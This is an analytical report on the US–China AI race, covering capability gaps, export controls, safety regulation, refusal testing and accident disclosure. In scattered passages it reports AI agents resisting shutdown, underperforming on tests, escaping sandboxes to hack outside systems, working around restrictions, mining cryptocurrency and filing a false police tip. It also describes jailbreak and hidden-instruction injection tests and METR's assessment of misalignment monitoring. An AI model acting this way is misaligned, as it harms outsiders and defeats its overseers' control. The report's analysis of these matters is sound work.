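The best public Chinese models seem to be three to eight months behind American models. The lower estimates come from general public tests, and the higher ones come from private tests and tests of hacking ability, so any single estimate should be quoted with the test it came from.

A month of lead represents more progress when AI is improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the newer pace, a four-month lead represents as much improvement as a lead of seven and a half months did before.

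### Why the gap in chips is larger than the gap in models

The American lead over China is much larger in compute than in model capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, China, with about a seventh as many chips as the United States, has about as many as the United States had two years ago. If capability depended only on chips, Chinese models would be about two years behind, but the measured gap is a third of that or less.

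Part of the explanation may be that counting chips by location misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese labs also seem to need fewer chips for a given result. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with about a sixteenth of the compute used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. A lab that follows others can save compute because it already knows which ideas worked. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with talented researchers but attributes much of their success to evading American controls and to distillation.

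A chip shortage may affect sales of models before it affects their quality. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

### Export controls and the ways around them

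American export controls cover chips and the machines that make them. China can't get the most important machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it struggles to make enough fast memory for AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Chinese labs have still obtained American chips. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting chips was simpler, because the controls covered their sale but not remote use. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

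A new American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is too recent to have affected any published model. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access completely.

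Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the best American models at release as before. Suppose a Chinese lab's models are always two months behind when they come out. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Releases from other Chinese labs could narrow the gap in the meantime, unless the rule slows them too.

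### Whether the controls slow China or strengthen it

Chinese executives say the controls hurt them. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, just as Chinese officials have a reason to call the controls useless. Moonshot's decision to turn away paying customers is stronger evidence, since a company with plenty of chips would not do that.

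But the controls have not clearly widened the gap between models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months, and in May 2026 it put the gap at four. In hacking, UK AISI measured a narrower gap in July 2026 than in 2025. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese labs kept up through the loopholes and would have drawn level without any controls. The data fit that explanation, but also the view that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks. If the new rule works as intended, the Chinese models of 2027 will be a better test of which is right.

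In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns that the controls may speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and lead companies to rearrange their supply chains to avoid future controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It also cites a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

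The two sides may be describing the same facts, because China could make more chips and still fall further behind. If Nvidia's output grows to two and a half times its size in a year, as new AI capacity has been doing worldwide, Huawei's output could rise by a quarter and still halve relative to Nvidia's.

Export controls on chips and on chipmaking machines also affect Chinese self-sufficiency differently. When American chips are unavailable, Huawei gains customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Someone who worries about Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore oppose the limits on chips and support the limits on machines.

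Ding thinks much depends on how soon AI transforms economies and armies. If this takes two years, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in ten years will be too late to matter, but if it takes ten, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply before the most important period. Ding expects the change to be slow. He has heard since 2017 that artificial general intelligence is two years away, and his research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. A reader replied that Ding barely considers that AI might speed up its own development. Within weeks of their release, AI agents already find flaws in widely used software, so at least some military uses will probably not take decades.

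### Why a lead might make AI safer

Dario Amodei made an early version of the case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might take the lead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. They might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help build better AI.

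That essay was mostly about power. Anthropic's 2026 paper adds an argument about safety, which runs as follows:

1. When Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.
2. Governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
3. A lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve both pressures, and would give democracies time to set rules for the technology.
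4. It would also put the United States in a stronger position to negotiate with China about safety.

The first three steps fit the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a larger known margin takes more precautions. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its paper how American labs would use the time. It proposes tightening the chip controls, stopping distillation and exporting more American AI. Amodei proposed limits on the pace of development four months later. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs to sell models, so it would benefit from the restrictions whether or not they made anyone safer.

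The paper also argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Those people can refuse, but AI could do the work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where China's security agencies already use facial recognition and mass monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities, and says better AI would make such repression cheaper and easier to export.

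This argument holds even without accidents, because a system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help them rule permanently. If they ruled the whole world, many people would count that as a global catastrophe. Someone who thinks this likely could reasonably accept a somewhat higher *a*, the risk from American development, in exchange for a longer lead.

Ding thinks it is a big leap to conclude that dictatorship will spread around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare such fears to the earlier American belief that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. It didn't, and AI may not determine a country's politics either. An American victory also has political risks. One danger of a race, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is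 that any group or individual controlling a sufficiently powerful system could use it to seize power. Democratic institutions make this harder, but a company or a president might control the system before those institutions could respond.

### A lead that defenders used

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example so far of using a lead for safety. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, judged it too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to organisations that protect important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

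By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and anyone could download it. The defenders had had about five months.

Some of that time was less useful than it seems, because finding flaws early protects people only if the repairs reach their computers quickly. Repairing a flaw also reveals to attackers where it was. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used Firefox repairs that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

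In the two-number model, keeping one model private provided a small amount of protection, *q*. Anthropic did not have to slow down to do this, and by June it was selling a new flagship, Fable 5. Using a lead this way does more against misuse than against loss of control, because a misaligned model inside Anthropic would have been just as dangerous during those five months.

### What a six-month delay would cost

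To reduce the risk of losing control, a lab may have to delay training or using a more capable model while it does safety work. Suppose that all American labs stop advancing for six months. If *L* is their lead in months and *r* is China's speed during the delay, as a multiple of the earlier American speed, the lead that remains is

*L* − 6*r*

| China's speed during the delay | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
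|---|---|---|---|
| Half the earlier American speed | Level | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| The same | 3 months behind | Level | 6 months ahead |
| One and a half times as fast | 6 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |

China might slow down because its labs would have fewer new American models to learn from, or speed up if its government saw a chance to take the lead and gave the labs more money and chips.

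If China kept advancing at the earlier American pace, a six-month American delay would turn the three-month US lead on public tests of general ability into a three-month deficit. The six-to-seven-month lead in hacking would almost disappear. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would shrink to between six and 18 months, which helps explain why supporters of a pause can also support export controls.

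The existing lead is long enough for shorter delays, like those of 2026. How much a delay achieves also depends on when it happens. Supporters of racing argue, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that safety research depends on having advanced models to study. If that is right, a lab would learn more by building a model and holding it back than by waiting to build it, but it would have to keep a potentially dangerous model secure in the meantime.

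If Chinese developers were as careful as American ones, falling behind would leave the United States with less power and income but would not make the world less safe. How much falling behind reduces safety depends on *b*, the risk from Chinese development, and on how much the delay had reduced *a*.

### Whether the leader would stop

American labs have had large leads before and did not publicly slow down. At some point since 2023, their lead on Epoch AI's index was 14 months, more than enough for a six-month delay. But the models of that time were much less dangerous, so the labs had less reason to slow down.

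The slowdowns of 2026 came when the American lead looked small. OpenAI paused in August in response to the Hugging Face break-in, a few weeks after Kimi K3 appeared and Axios declared the lead gone. Competition with China doesn't seem to have deterred OpenAI. Two slowdowns are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company's fear of its own systems can matter more to a decision to slow down than having time to spare.

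Competing American labs also share the national lead. A lab that paused alone for six months would probably lose its place to an American rival, even if China were two years behind. To use the whole lead for safety, the labs would need an agreement or a law that applied to all of them. Export controls can lengthen the lead, but they don't require American labs to slow down.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. The passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not the size of the leader's margin. The model by Stafford and colleagues supports his doubt better, because in it a capable and hostile laggard may respond to a gap by taking bigger risks.

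### Whether a close race is a reason to stop racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the assumptions behind racing but still argue against it. They model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The middle column of the table gives their payoffs, and they stress that only the order of the numbers matters. The last column subtracts an invented 1.5 points from each country's payoff whenever either one races, to represent the danger of a catastrophe.

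| What happens | Payoff to one country | The same, with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the middle column, racing is always the better choice. In the last column, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2.5) and to race if its rival races (0.5 against −1.5). The problem is then one of trust, as with the sea wall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race. They think China isn't certain to race and that American decisions will affect what it does.

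They also question whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate the others. If it couldn't, coming second would be much less frightening, and a country would gain even less by racing alone.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close race may be a reason for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

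If, for example, winning the race is worth 100 to a country, a truce 60 and losing 0, the country would expect to gain more from racing than from a truce only if its chance of winning is above 60%. A country with a 90% chance would refuse the truce, while two countries with even chances would both accept it.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line, and that each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last because better AI helps build better AI. They reply that this favours racing mainly for a country already well ahead, because when two countries are nearly level, the first steps gain little and the other side can match them. The reply is weaker if one side could make a sudden breakthrough that the other couldn't match in time.

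Their argument conflicts with Anthropic's claim that a large lead improves the prospects for talks. A lead gives the United States more to bargain with and gives China more reason to want a deal, but it also makes the United States less willing to accept limits. Ding points out that tighter controls could also damage the cooperation needed to check compliance with an agreement, especially if the checks relied on devices inside the chips. China's hostile response to Amodei's plan in September suggests that this risk is real.

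Uncertainty about the size of the lead makes a truce harder to reach. If each government believed its own country's tests of a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the United States would think it could win, and China would see little reason to accept terms that assumed it was far behind.

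## Whether Chinese developers are less careful

Americans often assume that Chinese developers are less careful. If that is true, a larger share of the world's risk comes from China, and American precautions achieve less. "Careful" is too vague to check, but outsiders can learn something about six parts of it: whether a developer is subject to a law, tests for dangerous abilities before release, publishes a safety policy, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, protects its model weights from theft, and reports accidents.

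### What Chinese law requires

China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect. A company must assess the safety of any service that could sway public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

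The required tests mostly cover what a model writes. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, listed 31 categories of risk for developers to test for, including incitement to subversion, age discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The 31 categories don't include loss of control or help with biological weapons.

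These rules clearly affect the models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Chinese companies can evidently train a model to avoid whole subjects when the government insists. Registration puts much less pressure on them to restrict what their models say about biology or hacking.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it to refer to political control as well as accident prevention. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A strict Chinese rule on AI safety may therefore do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

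The Interim Measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. A lab can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without registering it, which is a serious gap in any protection against loss of control. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI but gives developers no new duties, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

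### China's framework on loss of control

Chinese officials have thought about loss of control, even though the registration tests leave it out. On 14 September 2026, TC260 published a new version of its national guidance, drafted under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others that deliberately did badly when they noticed a test, and others that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last case closely resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in of July, though TC260 names no company.

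Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and TC260 wants monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to support it. TC260 also worries that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers had warned about.

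But the framework is nonbinding guidance, and TC260 calls innovation and development the top priority in the same passage where it calls for international norms on catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said of an earlier version that the CAC had not rushed to follow its generative AI rules with more binding law, and was relying on TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

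Some of the guidance has also been weak. In the 2025 version, TC260 acknowledged that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but its only proposed remedy was to better assess how security flaws spread, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) called "unsatisfying". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that, around the same time, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

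Guidance can become stricter. TC260's 31 categories began as a technical document and became a national standard in 2025. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report mainly covers problems such as data leaks but also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

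### What American law requires

No US federal law requires developers to make frontier models safe or sets tests that a model must pass, but the government can still stop a release. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that President Trump preferred voluntary partnerships to compulsory clearance in his executive order of June 2026. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

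Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by 4 December, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The most important binding rules come from California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

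| Duty | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before public release | Yes, for services that could sway opinion | No |
| Tests set by the state | Yes, mainly of content | No |
| A published plan for catastrophic risk | No | Yes, in California |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 1 to 4 hours for major cybersecurity incidents | Within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
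| Models used only inside the company | Exempt from the generative AI rules | Risk summaries to California |

California's law covers catastrophic risk more directly than China's rules do, but it lets each developer choose its own standard. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

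The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report the incident only if the model deceived it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could break into another company's computers without clearly meeting that description.

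### Testing and published policies

The leading American labs publish far more about dangerous abilities than the leading Chinese ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on covert abilities, misalignment, monitoring, sandboxing and the security of its weights. Outsiders also test some American models before release. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks didn't reveal an upper limit to the model's abilities, but METR judged from the available evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

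These tests are quick, and the developer decides what the testers see. Before Mythos 5.1 came out in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, along with Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

China also has a serious published policy, though not from a company at the frontier. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers hacking, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Developers can go ahead with a model in the green zone using routine precautions, but they need stronger safeguards in the yellow zone and should not go ahead in the red zone until they have reduced the risk.

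The laboratory then tested American and Chinese models against the framework. None crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry. Those results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since.

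Concordia's more recent monitoring is less reassuring. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia also reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from cheating on their tasks.

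Concordia's 2025 *State of AI Safety in China* report found that Chinese output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year (a newer edition came out in July 2026). Much of this research comes from universities, so it is better evidence of Chinese expertise than of what Moonshot or DeepSeek does before releasing a model.

DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about equal to an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filters on DeepSeek's service.

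### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
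| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The largest gap in scores is between the top three companies and the rest. The Chinese companies scored about the same as xAI and Meta, so nationality explains less of the difference than it first appears to. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people.

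The index depends heavily on published documents, which favours companies that publish. Chinese developers submit their registration tests to a regulator and get little credit for them. The institute acknowledged this problem in an earlier edition, noting that voluntary policies and information sharing are less customary among Chinese companies, which are already subject to national rules. A company could also score well by writing a good policy and then ignoring it. The December edition left out Moonshot, now the most important Chinese developer.

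But published policies do let outsiders catch a company breaking its word. Some of the worst evidence against Anthropic comes from its own reports.

### Resistance to harmful requests

Refusal tests are better evidence than policies because they measure what a model does. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports the clearest comparison, in which CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025.

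CAISI gave models harmful requests together with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, with malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow these instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or running malware.

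CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls on China, so it has a motive to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. The choice of jailbreak affects the results, because developers train their models against the jailbreaks they know, and the models might fail against others. Testing a downloaded copy also leaves out any filters on the company's own service, but this is realistic for an open-weight model because a criminal would also run it without them.

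Bias can't easily explain a difference as large as 94% versus 8%. Chinese evaluators have also found weaknesses in Chinese models. Concordia AI reported that the state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to ChinAI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also found high risks in Chinese models but kept most of the results anonymous. Users therefore can't tell which developers to avoid.

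More recent tests support a narrower conclusion. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show how much more often those models would have refused with them on. Britain's involvement makes the tests less dependent on one government, though Britain is an American ally.

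Moonshot did more to limit misuse in its next release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot gave up some performance in an area where developers compete. The precaution makes sense for an open model, because users can undo refusal training more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

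The model was still capable at hacking despite the precaution. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the improvement from one model to the next was five times as large as the cut. The new model also matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests.

### Keeping the weights secure

Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, so they have no reason to protect those weights after release. This makes it unfair to compare their security with that of American companies, which are trying to keep their weights private.

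Security still matters for unreleased models in both countries. If a misaligned model copied its own weights to outside computers, its developer might never be able to shut it down. TC260's new framework lists stolen weights and hijacked training among the risks to data centres, but there is little public evidence of how well Chinese labs prevent either.

American labs publish more than Chinese labs do, and some of what they publish is not reassuring. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to make the weights harder to steal, so it evidently thought its existing protection was inadequate for that model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists lapses described in the company's August report, including agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions.

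### Accidents and who reported them

The best-known cases of agents escaping from tests in 2026 involved American developers' models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

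In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The companies' explanations also deserve some suspicion. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that it later retreated from that statement. Giving a model internet access through a badly configured test is a failure of care, but so is the model's attack on outsiders, which the misconfiguration doesn't explain.

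At least one similar case happened in China. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers connected to Alibaba, describes how they built an agent called ROME. The paper reports that during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised security alarms, which the researchers traced to the agent. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either.

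The number of known cases in each country is a poor measure of how careful its developers are. American labs run more agents on more chips, so they have more chances for accidents. Their employees, outside evaluators and journalists also help make those accidents public. A Chinese lab with the same number of accidents might disclose fewer of them. American companies can be slow to disclose accidents too, as OpenAI was with the German forum.

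Official reporting rules do not fill the gap. China's deadlines of one to four hours apply to serious cybersecurity incidents, and the reports go to the authorities. Chinese agencies do sometimes warn the public, as in March 2026, when the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw (its logo is a lobster), according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In the United States, CAISI has published recommended practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, according to NIST, but developers don't have to follow them.

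### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic scored highest on the AI Safety Index, so its precautions are a useful test of how careful the best American developer is. In August 2026 the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and METR reviewed that conclusion in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than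 the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. An equally careless developer with a weaker model would look just as safe. Chinese labs may have avoided disasters for the same reason, which makes it hard to judge from the absence of disasters whether they are less careful than US labs.

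METR's other reviews were similarly mixed. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, METR did not find adequate support for the claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. By November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

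Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. It has since begun to give METR employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn even from an unusually open company.

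Chinese observers also have reasons to be sceptical of American developers. The Fudan analysis links Anthropic's safety warnings to its preparations to sell shares, and points out that the company released new flagship models within days of calling for a coordinated pause. The analysis is as open to national bias as a US government test of DeepSeek, but Anthropic does have a commercial interest. METR's findings are more useful than either side's suspicions, but there is no comparable published review of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

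### Whether *b* is higher than *a*

The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful about misuse is fairly strong. Their models have complied with harmful requests more often in the available tests, and most of the leading developers publish weights, which they can't withdraw. Moonshot took a real precaution by filtering data, but the model it released publicly is still very capable at hacking. An American company that released an equally capable model in the same way would deserve the same criticism.

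The evidence is much weaker for loss of control. The top three American labs have more detailed policies and more outside testing than Chinese labs, which probably makes them somewhat safer at the same level of capability. But nobody has shown that their methods would work on a much more capable system, and METR's review gives reasons to doubt it. xAI and Meta had no clear advantage over the Chinese companies on the index.

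A Chinese developer could create more risk per month than an American one and still add less in total, because American labs reach each level of capability first. Suppose the danger begins when a US lab builds the first system that could escape control, and ends *W* months later, when defences are good enough. American developers create risk for *W* months, but Chinese developers, who reach that level *L* months later, create it for only *W* − *L*. If monthly risks are small, a Chinese developer adds more risk over the whole period only if its monthly risk is more than *W*/(*W* − *L*) times an American developer's.

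| How long the danger lasts | American lead of 3 months | American lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 12 months | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 36 months | 1.09 times | 1.2 times |

The number of developers matters too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier, while Moonshot is the closest Chinese competitor. If these were the only four developers, the danger lasted 12 months and the American developers led by six months, Moonshot would have to be more than six times as dangerous per month as each American developer for *b* to exceed *a*. But *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven capable Chinese developers. If all seven were only six months behind, *b* would exceed *a* even if each were slightly safer than an American developer.

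At the end of 2026, more of the immediate risk of losing control of AI probably comes from the United States. American companies have the strongest models and about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies, and they use their agents heavily to develop new AI. The Chinese share would grow if the danger lasted for years or if several Chinese labs caught up. For misuse, *b* may already be higher, because the most capable model that anyone can download is Chinese.

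## How safety methods and dangerous capabilities cross borders

American and Chinese developers constantly learn from each other, so some safety improvements made in one country reach the other (the transfer, *t*, in the two-number model). But dangerous capabilities also spread between the two countries, often by the same routes, and they can arrive without the precautions used where they were developed.

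### Published research

In December 2022 Anthropic published a safety method called constitutional AI. Developers give a model a written list of principles, have it use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and train it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Its choices replace human ratings as the reward in further training.

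Two years later, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3 that it had used the constitutional AI approach. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used V3's own votes on the quality of responses as feedback.

Anthropic designed constitutional AI to make a model harmless without making it evasive. DeepSeek used the method for a different purpose, crediting it with better scores on open-ended tests of answer quality. DeepSeek's technical report gives results for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but none on whether the model would help with weapons.

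The method probably spread because it is useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models safer and more useful, so a lab would adopt it even if it cared nothing about safety. Such a lab would not have the same reason to adopt a method that only made a model less likely to deceive its developers.

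Since 2017, American researchers have collaborated more often with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Some of this joint work is on AI safety, but Americans write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

### Researchers who move

When researchers change jobs, they take knowledge that papers leave out, including what they learned from most of the experiments that failed. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the institute led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical to train, and developers worldwide adopted them.

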